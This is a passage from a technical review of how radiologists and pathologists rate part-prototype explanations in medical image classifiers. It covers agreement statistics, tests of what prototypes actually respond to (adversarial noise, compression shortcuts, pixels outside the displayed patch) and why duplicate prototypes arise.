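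The second measure, localization consistency, tracks how much a prototype's location varies between patients. It is the distance between the centre of the matching volume in one scan and the average centre over all test scans, divided by the diagonal of the volume. A value of 0 means that the prototype never moves. The average was 0.016, which is very consistent. However, the researchers had aligned all the scans to one template before training, so the same coordinates contain roughly the same anatomy in every patient. A low value shows that a prototype matches at similar coordinates across scans, but not what it responds to there.

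Across only five models, those with purer prototypes were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.89 between entropy and the F1 score. The more accurate models also found more prototypes per scan (a correlation of 0.91), so it is hard to tell whether purity contributed to their accuracy.

#### Removing what the radiologists rejected

De Santi and colleagues then switched off the prototypes that failed on pattern. Balanced accuracy stayed at 82%. Sensitivity, the share of Alzheimer's patients that the models detected, fell from 76% to 74%, and no change was statistically significant. They conclude that the models became more compact and more coherent without losing accuracy.

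This is encouraging but covers very few prototypes. The results for each model imply that only four of the 35 prototypes failed on pattern, one in each of four models. The fifth model lost no prototypes, so its accuracy could not have changed. Prototypes that failed only on location were kept. With five models to compare, a statistical test would detect only a large effect.

The result shows that a model can often work without a single prototype that radiologists reject, but not that rejected prototypes are generally useless. When Donnelly's group removed one irrelevant-looking prototype from a skin-lesion model, accuracy dropped sharply.

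### Ratings of breast, spine and tissue prototypes

Four smaller studies used simpler questions. Carloni's doctoral thesis, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (2025), describes a 2022 study in which a radiologist with 16 years of experience rated ProtoPNet's prototypes for breast masses. Two radiologists rated prototypes for breast tomosynthesis in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, and two others rated prototypes for broken vertebrae in *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes*. Three pathologists rated prototypes for microscope images of breast tissue in *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*.

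| Images | Raters | Question | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses in mammograms | 1 radiologist | How specific is the prototype to its class? | 1–5 | acceptable: 50% of benign, about 88% of malignant |
| Lesions in tomosynthesis | 2 radiologists | How clinically significant is the prototype? | 1–5, acceptable from 3 | benign: 3 and 4 of 5; malignant: 2 and 0 of 5 |
| Vertebral fractures | 2 radiologists | Are the closest prototypes relevant to the fracture grade? | yes/no | yes for 100% and 84% of test images |
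| Vertebral fractures | 2 radiologists | Do the matching parts look alike? | yes/no | yes for 59% and 65% of test images |
| Breast tissue | 3 pathologists | How relevant is the highlighted part to the class? | 0–3 | ProtoPNet: 59% of the maximum; pseudo-class models: 68–78% |

None of these studies reports a kappa or an ICC, but two of them give enough detail to work one out. In the tomosynthesis study, one radiologist accepted two malignant prototypes and the other accepted none, so they disagreed on two. On the five benign prototypes, they must have disagreed on either one or three. They therefore agreed on either seven or five of the ten prototypes. Chance agreement was 0.50, so kappa is either 0.4 or 0.

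In the vertebral study, one radiologist found the prototypes relevant for every test image and the other did so for 84%, so the two agreed on 84% of the images. When one rater always says yes, the agreement expected by chance equals the other rater's share of yes answers. Here that is also 84%, so kappa is 0 even though the radiologists agreed on most images. Their ratings can't show whether they would recognise the same bad explanations, because one of them never rated any as bad.

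#### Opposite preferences in two breast studies

Carloni's radiologist preferred the malignant prototypes, while the tomosynthesis radiologists preferred the benign ones, rating them 3.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for the malignant ones. Both studies used ProtoPNet on images cropped around a lesion, and they share several authors, including a breast radiologist who may have been a rater in both. They differ in image type and in the wording of the question. With so few prototypes, either result could also be specific to one trained model.

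Carloni gives a medical explanation for the preference for malignant prototypes. A suspicious feature such as a spiculated margin is easy to detect, and seeing it in just one view justifies further tests. Calling a mass benign requires a careful look at both views and at the overlapping tissue, which a single patch can't show. This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply at least partly to tomosynthesis, where the ratings favored benign prototypes.

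Carloni averages the ratings into what he calls sentiment scores, weighting each rating by its own value so that high ratings count for more. If one prototype is rated 1 and another 5, the ordinary average is 3, but Carloni's formula gives (1 × 1 + 5 × 5) / (1 + 5) = 4.3. The benign prototypes scored 2.8 by this formula, so their ordinary average was at most 2.8 and probably lower. Carloni lists alignment with a radiologist's viewpoint among the thesis's main findings, but also writes that the weak benign explanations currently rule out clinical use, and acknowledges that one radiologist is too few, given how much raters vary.

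#### Relevant prototypes that do not look similar

In three of the studies, clinicians also judged whether the part of the image that matched a prototype resembled it. A part-prototype explanation depends on this resemblance, and the ratings were mixed. The radiologist in Carloni's study found clinical similarity in 20 of 30 cases. In the tomosynthesis study, one radiologist found it in 14 of 22 cases and the other in 10. One of them remarked that parts of the explanation didn't fit the signs radiologists learn to read, and suggested that the computer probably works with a different greyscale.

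The same two radiologists trusted 13 and 7 of the 22 classifications when they saw the explanations, so they disagreed on at least six. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault here, because the model's balanced accuracy was only 70%. (Whether explanations improve clinicians' own diagnoses is a separate question, which takes a different kind of study.)

The vertebral study shows how much ratings of relevance and visual similarity can differ. Radiologists saw the three closest prototypes for each of the 32 test images with moderate or severe fractures, and an image counted as a "yes" if the radiologist approved at least two. One radiologist found the prototypes relevant for all 32 images but visually similar for only 59%. This radiologist may have called a prototype relevant because the vertebra it came from had the same kind of fracture, even though the highlighted parts looked different. If so,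 the relevance rating describes the training image more than the prototype.

The radiologists disagreed about similarity mostly for moderate fractures, where the figure was 33% for the first radiologist and 61% for the second. For severe fractures, their figures were nearly equal, at 72% and 71%. The first radiologist's figures would give 50% overall, not the published 59%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The model in the main experiments had only three prototypes per class, so the 96 pairs of images and prototypes that each radiologist saw repeated the same few prototypes.

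#### Three pathologists and the spread of their ratings

The pseudo-class study has the most careful rating procedure of the four. It starts from the suspicion that ProtoPNet learns irrelevant prototypes because two classes are too easy to separate. It divides the training images of each class into two, four or eight clusters of similar images and trains the model to recognise each cluster as a separate class. The three pathologists rated the prototypes independently and didn't know which model each one came from, but they did know which diagnosis each prototype was supposed to support.

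The average relevance rose from 59% of the maximum for ProtoPNet to 73% with two clusters and 78% with eight. On the pathologists' scale, 59% corresponds to an average rating of 1.8, slightly below "somewhat relevant", and 78% to an average of 2.3. The pathologists were blind to the model, so they couldn't have favoured the new method on purpose.

The standard deviation of the three pathologists' ratings averaged 0.67 for ProtoPNet and 0.54 for the version with two clusters. The paper doesn't state whether the formula divides by the number of raters or by one less. When one pathologist differs from the other two by one point, the standard deviation is 0.47 with the first formula and 0.58 with the second. If the pathologists had picked grades at random, with all four equally likely, the average would be 0.83 with the first and 1.02 with the second.

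The value for ProtoPNet's benign prototypes was 0.80, which is close to the random level under one formula and somewhat below it under the other. So the pathologists agreed little on these prototypes, which the average relevance of 64% does not show. The lower spread for the pseudo-class models suggests more agreement, but some of the drop may have come from the scale, because ratings have less room to differ when most are near the maximum of 3.

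The study also shows that ratings can depend heavily on which trained model clinicians see. In three training runs of ProtoPNet with the same architecture, the relevance of the malignant prototypes was 4%, 63% and 71%. With two clusters, the pseudo-class model's results ranged from 71% to 83%. The mammography, tomosynthesis and vertebral ratings each appear to come from a single trained model, so they might have been considerably different with a second training run.

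### A plausible prototype and an agreed meaning

All of these surveys ask clinicians whether a prototype is relevant, significant, typical of its class or in the right place. Two clinicians can agree on that without agreeing on what the prototype shows. Suppose that in the example with 20 prototypes, the clinicians name the type of mass margin in each of the 17 they both accepted. They choose among four BI-RADS terms (circumscribed, obscured, indistinct and spiculated), use each about equally often, and pick the same term for 10 of the 17, a raw agreement of 0.59. Chance agreement is only 0.25, so kappa is 0.45. That is about the same as for their decisions to accept or reject, even though they would describe the margin differently for seven of the 17 prototypes.

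The design of the surveys makes approval more likely, because raters usually know which diagnosis a prototype supports, as the trauma surgeon presumably did. Someone who sees a grey patch labelled "malignant" may find an indistinct margin that they would not have mentioned otherwise. De Santi's pattern statement needs this information because its criteria differ for normal and Alzheimer's prototypes. Newer work still tells raters the diagnosis. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to heart recordings (ECGs), raters judge whether a highlighted interval is a good example of the predicted diagnosis. They also choose the better of two models' prototypes, which helps to rank the models even if a rater approves of nearly everything, although they may also answer "both".

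De Santi's radiologists saw only one patch for each prototype, its strongest match, which can similarly hide a mixture like the one Pathak's group found in mammograms.

The prototype studies also lack a control to show how often clinicians approve of something meaningless. *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears* describes a suitable control, though its model has no part-prototypes. Two blood pathologists rated the biological plausibility of the cells the model had highlighted, from 1 to 5, and did the same for sets of 20 randomly chosen cells from the same patients. They saw them in random order and did not know which were which. A prototype study could use random patches from images of the same class as its control. If radiologists accepted 60% of random malignant patches, an 88% acceptance rate for malignant prototypes would be much less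 impressive.

#### Asking pathologists for names

Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, came closer to asking what learned patterns mean. They cut very large microscope slides into small patches and used a foundation model to represent each patch as 512 numbers. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converted these into 2,048 numbers, only about ten of which were nonzero for each patch. Across millions of patches, only 74 of the 2,048 positions were ever active. Sun's group treated each of these 74 as a possible concept and displayed it using the ten patches, from a set of 20,000, that activated it most. Unlike ordinary prototypes, these concepts are learned before the classifier exists, but the user sees the same kind of display.

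Pathologists named the concepts based on the ten patches. The autoencoder learns without diagnosis labels, so a concept doesn't yet belong to a class that could suggest a name. The concepts included types of gland structure, cell features, and artefacts such as out-of-focus areas. One pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts found in lymph-node slides and 86% of those in prostate slides showed a single pathology feature. Sun and colleagues used the names to disable concepts for artefacts and other irrelevant features, then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% on the lymph-node slides and stayed at 91.6% on the prostate slides.

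Still, the 75% and 86% figures reflect one person's opinion that the patches belong together. The paper doesn't report whether different pathologists chose the same names, so it provides evidence about the prototypes' content but very little about their names.

No published study appears to have asked several clinicians to name a medical part-prototype model's prototypes independently, without the class label, and then measured how often the names match. Among studies of part-prototype models, De Santi's comes closest, because both of its radiologists commented on dilated ventricles for the same prototype. However, this was only one of 35 prototypes, and the radiologists knew its class.

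*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) measured agreement between independent interpretations, though not of prototypes. Four pathologists viewed images generated to show what a tissue classifier responds to, and each assigned every image a class or marked it as uncertain. The paper reports several agreement statistics, interpreting agreement as a sign that the images are consistently readable and explicitly not as validation of the model. However, the pathologists chose from the classifier's own list of classes. The equivalent for prototypes would be asking whether a patch looks benign or malignant, when the question is which finding it shows.

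#### Measuring agreement on names

Names are harder to compare than ratings because several names can fit the same patch. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024) dealt with this by recording whether each pathologist had used each of nine labels for each image. The researchers then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, separately for each label. With prototypes and the BI-RADS lexicon, the same method could show, for example, that radiologists agree well on spiculated margins but poorly on indistinct ones.

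Low agreement on names can also come from the vocabulary. *CheXthought* (2026) collected 47,297 readings of 22,712 chest X-rays, with at least two radiologists per image. For the label "Pleural Other", Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23. The label covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the membrane around the lungs. Readers tended to name these individually instead of using the umbrella term, so they may have been counted as disagreeing even when they saw the same thing.

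The same could happen with a prototype that one radiologist calls a mass and another calls a spiculated margin. Researchers could guard against this by calculating agreement at several levels of the lexicon, first for masses versus calcifications and then for shape, margin and the other descriptors. Agreement would also depend on who the raters are. In the chest X-ray readings, kappa was between 0.75 and 0.77 for pairs that included a senior radiologist, and between 0.70 and 0.73 for pairs of trainees. These radiologists had whole images and familiar labels, so agreement on small, unlabelled patches would probably be lower.

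## Tests of what a prototype responds to

A clinician who names or approves a prototype judges an image patch, but the model compares lists of numbers computed from the image. A radiologist may therefore recognise a spiculated mass in a patch that the model matched on its brightness, texture or compression artefacts. Agreement among ten radiologists wouldn't rule this out, because all ten would be looking at the same patch.

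The mismatch can arise because two patches can be close in the model's feature space without looking alike, or because the feature values at one location can depend on pixels outside the displayed patch. Researchers test for both by changing an image and checking whether the prototype's score changes. Most of these experiments used photographs of birds and cars, so their exact figures don't carry over to medicine, but the medical models use the same kinds of network and often the same code.

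### Similar to the model, different to the eye

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that a ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on bird photographs.

Researchers looked for image patches that a model scores as similar but a person would not. They started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that sensibly matched part of it, such as a bird's head. They then calculated faint noise that would lower the prototype's similarity to the head and raise its similarity to another part, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In their examples, the model still classified the species correctly, but the head prototype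 now matched the bird's stomach.

They repeated the attack on 200 photographs, trying the five strongest prototypes in each, and counted it as a success if at least one moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 network and 93.0% with the larger ResNet-34. Training the models on images with similar noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

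Noise like this doesn't occur by accident, and most neural networks are vulnerable to it. The experiment shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible likeness, but it doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs in ordinary images.

The test of the other direction is closer to what could happen in a hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 bird species at random and saved their training images as low-quality JPEG files. This compression leaves traces that people barely see. They then showed the trained models test images of these species with and without compression. Without compression, the similarity to the strongest prototype dropped sharply.

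| Network | Accuracy, same species compressed as in training | Accuracy, nothing compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These averages understate the effect. The images of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the species with compressed training images. If each half has about the same number of test images, accuracy on those species fell by 63 to 72 points. The compression had become a shortcut, but the explanation didn't reveal this because it only showed the user a patch of one bird next to a similar patch of another.

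Something similar could happen in a medical dataset if one hospital supplied most of the cancer images and stored its images differently. A prototype from that hospital might show a recognisable mass even though much of its score came from the file format. Inspecting prototypes can reveal shortcuts such as a metal marker or a coloured sticker, but not those that people can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images, could have the same effect. They consider the problem more serious in medical imaging than in bird images, where anyone can spot a nonsensical match.

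Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made accuracy nearly the same with and without compression (74.7% and 76.3% for ResNet-18). It also made the similarity scores steadier, but didn't completely eliminate the problem.

### Which property produced the match

Even when two patches do look alike, a user can't tell which of their shared properties mattered. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured this for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. They made five altered versions of each photograph:

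- Hue: they shifted all the colours.
- Saturation: they blended the image with a grey version of itself.
- Contrast: they blended it with a uniform grey.
- Shape: they shifted the pixels along a wave, which bends outlines.
- Texture: they applied a filter that removes fine detail but keeps the overall shape.

They adjusted the strength of the changes so that each moved the images equally far in the model's feature space on average. The importance of a property for one image is the drop in similarity at the place where the prototype matched:

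φ = g − ĝ, where g is the similarity to the original image and ĝ is the similarity to the altered one.

A prototype's overall score is the average of these drops over all training images, weighted by g so that images without the pattern have little effect. Suppose three images have similarities of 4, 3 and 1 to a prototype, and a change of hue lowers them by 2, 1 and 0. The weighted average is (4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 3 + 1), or about 1.4, whereas the plain average is 1.

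The scores often agreed with what a person would guess from the patch, but some prototypes were misleading. One that showed a bird's red webbed feet depended mostly on hue and little on shape, although a person might assume it detected webbing. Photographs of other species that matched this prototype also showed red feet, which supported this reading. Another prototype appeared to be a red eye, but hue had little importance for it, and it also matched black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

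Nauta and colleagues partly acknowledge the method's limits. Removing texture can also soften outlines, so the five properties aren't fully separate. Their evidence that the scores carry over to new images is confusing, because they report no significant difference between scores from training and test images but give p-values below 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which would normally mean a highly significant difference.

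Mammograms and X-rays are grey, so a medical version of the test would omit hue and saturation. It would keep contrast, shape and texture, which all matter to radiologists. However, a score for "shape" could not show whether a prototype responds to a mass's irregular shape or to its spiculated margin, because bending the image changes both.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, similarly object that a user may learn from such scores that texture matters without learning which texture. To show more examples of a prototype, they replace its single vector with a ball in feature space, defined by a centre and a radius. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, so any training patch inside it can represent the prototype equally well. The user looks at several of these patches and works out what they share, such as a particular shade of blue.

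This should help a radiologist notice that a prototype mixes masses with calcifications. It can't separate properties that always occur together, such as a mass's bright centre and its spicules, or reveal a compression trace, which is invisible in every patch.

### Pixels outside the patch

The patch displays are accurate only if a location in the feature map reflects the pixels at the same position. But each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so the area of the image that can influence one location, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the receptive field is 427 × 427 pixels. ProtoPNet's usual input is 224 × 224 pixels, so every location can in principle depend on the entire image.

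In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters in practice, again with birds. They found the highest-scoring prototype in each photograph and drew the usual box around its match. They then altered the pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's score as much as possible, leaving those inside unchanged. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it couldn't change.

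The similarity score changed in all four models tested. In one example it fell by 75%, equivalent to a drop from 4 to 1, although the displayed patch had not changed. The other measures were how far the box moved, how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, and how much accuracy the model lost. ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box. TesNet, a variant that compares the directions of vectors instead of the distances between them, did best.

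Sacha and colleagues reduced the effect by changing the training. They passed each image through the network twice, masking everything outside the matching region the second time, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also masked random rectangles in the training images. This made all four models more robust, but the second pass increased training time by about 40%.

Like Hoffmann's noise, these alterations are a worst case. A less extreme experiment suggests that a match usually depends on a fairly small area. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) used methods that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels that contributed most to it. For ProtoPNet's bird prototypes with ResNet-50, blackening fewer than 2% of the pixels removed 80% of the similarity on average.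 In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one location in the 7 × 7 grid. However, those pixels may lie outside the displayed patch.

Researchers tested the displays by blackening the pixels that each method marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity to the prototype remained. If a display is good, blackening the pixels it marks should remove most of the similarity. For ProtoPNet, an average of 39% of the similarity remained with the standard display and 31% with the best tracing method, compared with 77% for random pixels. The standard display was therefore imprecise but informative. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the standard display was barely better than random, with 98% of the similarity remaining compared with 99% for random pixels.

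The poor display made the model look worse. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its patch overlapped the bird. By this measure, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes counted as background with the standard display, but only 0.5% did with the best tracing method. For ProtoPNet with the same network, the figures were 2.1% and 1.4%. The difference was smaller partly because ProtoPNet's images were cropped around the bird, which left little background for prototypes to show.

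This makes the mammography results of Pathak's group harder to interpret, because the group placed a square at each prototype's best match. Some prototypes that appeared to encode normal tissue may depend on a nearby lesion, and vice versa. Mammograms, like the uncropped bird photographs, contain a lot of background, but we can't infer from the ProtoTree results how many mammography prototypes would change category with a better display. Even a better display wouldn't settle what the prototypes mean because, as Xu-Darme and colleagues point out, a model can use the right object and still base its decision on something people don't understand.

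### Whether people see the same thing twice

The experiments so far measured the model's response to altered images. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, asked people about unaltered images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs with their wild relatives. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a qualification test. Because ProtoPNet's rectangles can include areas that the prototype didn't match, the researchers outlined only the region where the similarity map was above 70%.

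Workers judged whether prototypes showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In a second task, they judged whether a prototype and its match in a new image showed the same concept. In a third, they saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image and guessed which class the model had chosen.

| Model | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match alike | Model's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
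| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

Even for the best model, workers accepted fewer than half of the matches. The gap was clearest for ProtoTree, where workers found 90% of the prototypes acceptable but only 35% of the matches alike. ProtoTree would have scored very highly in a study that showed people only the prototypes. The radiologists' ratings of prototypes for vertebral fractures showed a similar but smaller gap.

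The high figures in the last column are consistent with this, because workers could guess the model's choice without recognising what the prototypes showed. Each prototype was labelled with its class number and a percentage for the strength of its match, so workers could guess from the class number that came up most often. The task also left out images for which the top ten prototypes alone would have led to a different decision.

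Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier can be accurate even when its matches look wrong, because an image only needs to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, not close in absolute terms. They trained TesNet on their seven animal classes with one prototype per class. It reached about 88% accuracy, but the prototypes were very dissimilar to their matches. Medical models often have just two classes, so the same weakness could affect them. Such a model would classify a malignant mass correctly even if it resembled neither prototype, as long as it was slightly closer to the malignant one.

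The workers were lay people, and many of the bird species in the study look alike to anyone who isn't a birdwatcher. A radiologist might see similarities between two masses, or differences in their margins, that a lay person would miss, so the 43% figure is not an estimate for medicine.

### A retinal model that sees small areas

One way to keep outside pixels from affecting a prototype's response is to restrict the network's receptive field. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) did this for retinal scans in *This actually looks like that*. Their model, Proto-BagNet, replaces ProtoPNet's usual network with BagNet, which has a receptive field of 33 × 33 pixels. The scans measure 496 × 496 pixels, so each location in the feature map depends on 0.4% of the image, whereas with ResNet-50 it could depend on about 74%.

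Djoumessi and colleagues trained a model to detect drusen, the retinal deposits characteristic of age-related macular degeneration, in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They used 34,962 scans for training and validation and 498 for testing. The model has five prototypes for drusen and five for healthy retinas. It averages each prototype's five best matches, and each prototype counts only toward its own class.

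An ophthalmologist looked at the five drusen prototypes without the surrounding image and described them as follows:

1. soft drusen
2. two drusen in transformation
3. typical drusen
4. drusen with thinning of the retinal pigment epithelium (a layer of cells beneath the retina) and a dense substance inside
5. drusen with thinning of the same layer, probably in transformation.

This is a better test than asking whether a prototype is relevant, because she had to say what she saw. The group then obtained annotations of the five training scans the prototypes came from. It reports that all five prototypes came from marked drusen, although one box lies slightly above its mark, probably because of an inaccurate click. Five is a small sample. If only 55% of such prototypes came from drusen, all five would still come from drusen about 5% of the time.

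The next test used 40 scans in which an ophthalmologist had marked the drusen. Djoumessi and colleagues took the regions that best matched each drusen prototype and calculated the proportion that contained a marked lesion (the precision). It was 0.87 for the single best match and 0.84 for the best five, and never fell below 0.83. In one scan labelled as diseased, the ophthalmologist found no drusen, and the model had highlighted deposits and folds of another kind.

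A precision of 0.84 is strong evidence that the prototypes respond to places with drusen. But any druse counted as a hit for any prototype. The test didn't check whether the prototype described as soft drusen matched soft drusen in other patients, so the names of the five subtypes are based on one expert's reading of one patch each. Precision also doesn't count the drusen that the model missed.

In the last test, the group masked everything in the scans except the regions that the model had identified as its best matches, then classified the scans again. The AUC hardly changed (0.9918 with masking and 0.9916 without). When they also masked the regions for a drusen prototype in diseased scans, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average. When they masked the regions for a healthy prototype in healthy scans, the probability of drusen rose by 0.27.

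The displayed regions were therefore sufficient for the decision, and removing them changed it in the expected direction. Their sufficiency follows largely from the narrow receptive field, which is designed so that a user who sees the 33 × 33 squares has seen essentially everything that produced the score. The display still has to match the network. When the group applied ProtoPNet's standard box-drawing rule to Proto-BagNet, the boxes again covered nearly the whole retina.

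The narrow view lowered sensitivity. Proto-BagNet detected 94.0% of the 248 drusen cases in the test scans, missing about 15, while ProtoPNet detected 99.6%, missing one. (A supplementary table gives ProtoPNet 98%, or about five missed cases.) Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable, but acknowledge that some of their changes trade off against accuracy. They also chose a favourable task, since drusen are small enough to fit in the square. An enlarged heart wouldn't fit, nor would calcifications spread through a segment of the breast. MedicalPatchNet makes a similar trade-off on chest X-rays, with larger squares.

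Limiting the receptive field also doesn't ensure that patches with similar features look alike. Every small square of an image contains compression traces and scanner noise. If the scans with drusen had come from a different device than the scans without, Proto-BagNet could have learned that difference too, and the occlusion test would probably not have exposed it.

### What recognition establishes

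When a clinician recognises a finding in a patch, this establishes that the patch contains something with a medical name. That matters because an explanation that shows nothing recognisable is useless to a clinician, whatever the model computes. If the finding recurs in the top-k patches, it is at least associated with a strong match. Adding more raters can't establish whether the finding causes the match, because that depends on how the model computes it.

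Whatever a Proto-BagNet prototype responds to must lie inside a small square, so a clinician who sees a druse there has few other explanations to consider. A prototype in an ordinary ProtoPNet could be responding to the finding, something that accompanies it, or pixels elsewhere in the image.

Researchers could test whether a prototype's name is right by editing an image and measuring how the prototype's score changes. Suppose radiologists agree that a prototype shows spiculated margins, and its presence score in a mammogram is 0.9 on PIP-Net's scale. Researchers could make two edited copies of the mammogram, one with the spicules smoothed away and the bright centre of the mass kept, and one with the centre dimmed and the spicules kept. If the score falls to 0.2 in the first copy and stays at 0.8 in the second, the name is probably right. If the results are the other way round, the prototype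 encodes a bright centre, despite the radiologists' agreement. The edits would have to look natural and be of similar strength, and the test would need a control edit elsewhere in the breast, because editing itself can also change the score.

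## Why several prototypes encode the same pattern

Editing an image can show that a prototype encodes spiculated margins, but another prototype in the same model may encode them too. Pathak and colleagues published eight prototypes for each model they trained on CBIS-DDSM, and in one model, three of the eight showed irregular masses with spiculated margins. On CMMD, ProtoPNet learned several prototypes of the pectoral muscle. In a malignant mammogram from the same dataset, most of the prototypes that BRAIxProtoPNet++ matched pointed to a single region.

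Duplicate prototypes are two or more prototypes in one model that encode the same pattern or category. They can make an explanation misleading even if each one is sound, because a radiologist may take three matches for three separate reasons. They also leave less room for other findings. On average, 314 of ProtoPNet's 400 prototypes contributed positively to the scores of a CBIS-DDSM mammogram, but a screen has room for only a few. If the three strongest all show spiculated margins, the radiologist won't see that the model also responded to calcifications.

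### Uniqueness depends on the size of the model

Pathak and colleagues measure duplication with a uniqueness score, which is the number of different lesion categories among the relevant prototypes divided by the number of relevant prototypes. In one training run, BRAIxProtoPNet++ had 135 relevant prototypes in 33 categories, or about four per category, so its uniqueness was 0.24. In one run, PIP-Net had 16 relevant prototypes in 10 categories, a uniqueness of 0.625. Over three runs, uniqueness averaged 0.13 for ProtoPNet, 0.31 for BRAIxProtoPNet++ and 0.53 for PIP-Net.

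PIP-Net's lead comes largely from its small number of prototypes. A model with a single relevant prototype would score a perfect 1. Suppose someone deleted relevant prototypes from BRAIxProtoPNet++ at random until only 16 were left. If each of the 33 categories had about four prototypes to begin with, the remaining 16 would cover about 13 categories on average. Uniqueness would rise from 0.24 to about 0.8, well above PIP-Net's score, although the model would have lost 20 of its categories. (The categories are probably not that evenly filled, so the real increase would be smaller.)

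Pathak and colleagues therefore recommend reading uniqueness together with coverage, which was 0.25 for BRAIxProtoPNet++ and 0.10 for PIP-Net. The fairest comparison is between ProtoPNet and BRAIxProtoPNet++, because each has 400 prototypes, of which about a third are relevant. BRAIxProtoPNet++ scored about twice as high as ProtoPNet on both measures.

Uniqueness also measures duplication only indirectly. A prototype's category can depend on one or two patches out of ten, so two prototypes may share a category even though most of their patches differ. The score would leave out the repeated pectoral-muscle prototypes, because it covers only prototypes that match a marked lesion. And two nearly identical prototypes count as different if one has slightly more patches showing spiculated masses and the other has slightly more showing indistinct ones.

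### How training produces duplicates

One cause is that ProtoPNet assigns a fixed number of prototypes to each class. The mammography model had 400 prototypes for two classes, so it had 200 for "malignant", regardless of how many signs of cancer were needed for classification. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work in which redundancy grew with the number of prototypes per class.

All 200 prototypes are trained to reduce the same classification error. Suppose spiculated margins separate malignant from benign images better than any other pattern. Any malignant prototype that moves toward encoding a spiculated margin then raises the malignant score in the right images. The other prototypes affect how much this move helps only by changing the error that remains. Once the model classifies most cancers confidently, learning a rarer sign reduces that error very little, so the surplus prototypes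 tend to stay near the patterns learned first.

The cluster and separation costs don't push prototypes of the same class apart, because neither includes the distance between them. If the nearest malignant prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from a malignant image, the cluster cost for that image is 0.1, whether a second malignant prototype lies at the same point or far away.

A classifier may need only a few distinct findings to predict a binary label. If its fixed number of prototypes exceeds the number of useful patterns, the extra prototypes have to either repeat a useful pattern or encode something irrelevant.

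In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that duplicates are inevitable under ordinary training. They start from neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to converge toward their average late in training. If all the features of malignant images converged to one point, every malignant prototype would converge to that point too, and ten prototypes would carry no more information than one.

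Real training may stop well short of this limit. The argument also requires the features to collapse at every location in the image. That seems unlikely in mammograms, since benign and malignant images contain the same ordinary tissue, whose features can't converge to both class averages.

PIP-Net's alignment loss discourages exact copies of a prototype by favouring a single prototype at each location. But prototypes can respond to different parts of the same mass, or to the same kind of mass in different images. This may be why PIP-Net's 16 relevant prototypes covered only 10 categories.

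### Why accuracy does not reveal them

Suppose two PIP-Net prototypes both encode spiculated margins. Each has a weight of 2 for "malignant" and a presence score of 0.9, so together they add 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 points to the malignant score. In another model, a single prototype with a weight of 4 and the same presence score also adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points. The two models make the same prediction, but the first model's explanation lists two findings and the second's lists one.

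The usual ways of simplifying a model don't reliably remove the extra prototype either. PIP-Net encourages small weights by compressing the class total, which is 3.6 in both cases. A penalty on the sum of the weights would also be the same in both cases, since 2 + 2 = 4. A penalty on the squares of the weights would even be lower for the pair (2² + 2² = 8) than for the single prototype (4² = 16).

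Duplicate prototypes make a model harder to correct. A clinician who disables one of the two prototypes removes only 1.8 of the 3.6 points. This matters most for shortcuts, which many prototypes can encode. In the skin-lesion model that Nauta's group corrected, 43 prototypes overlapped with the coloured calibration patches, and disabling only the most obvious ones might have left much of the shortcut in place.

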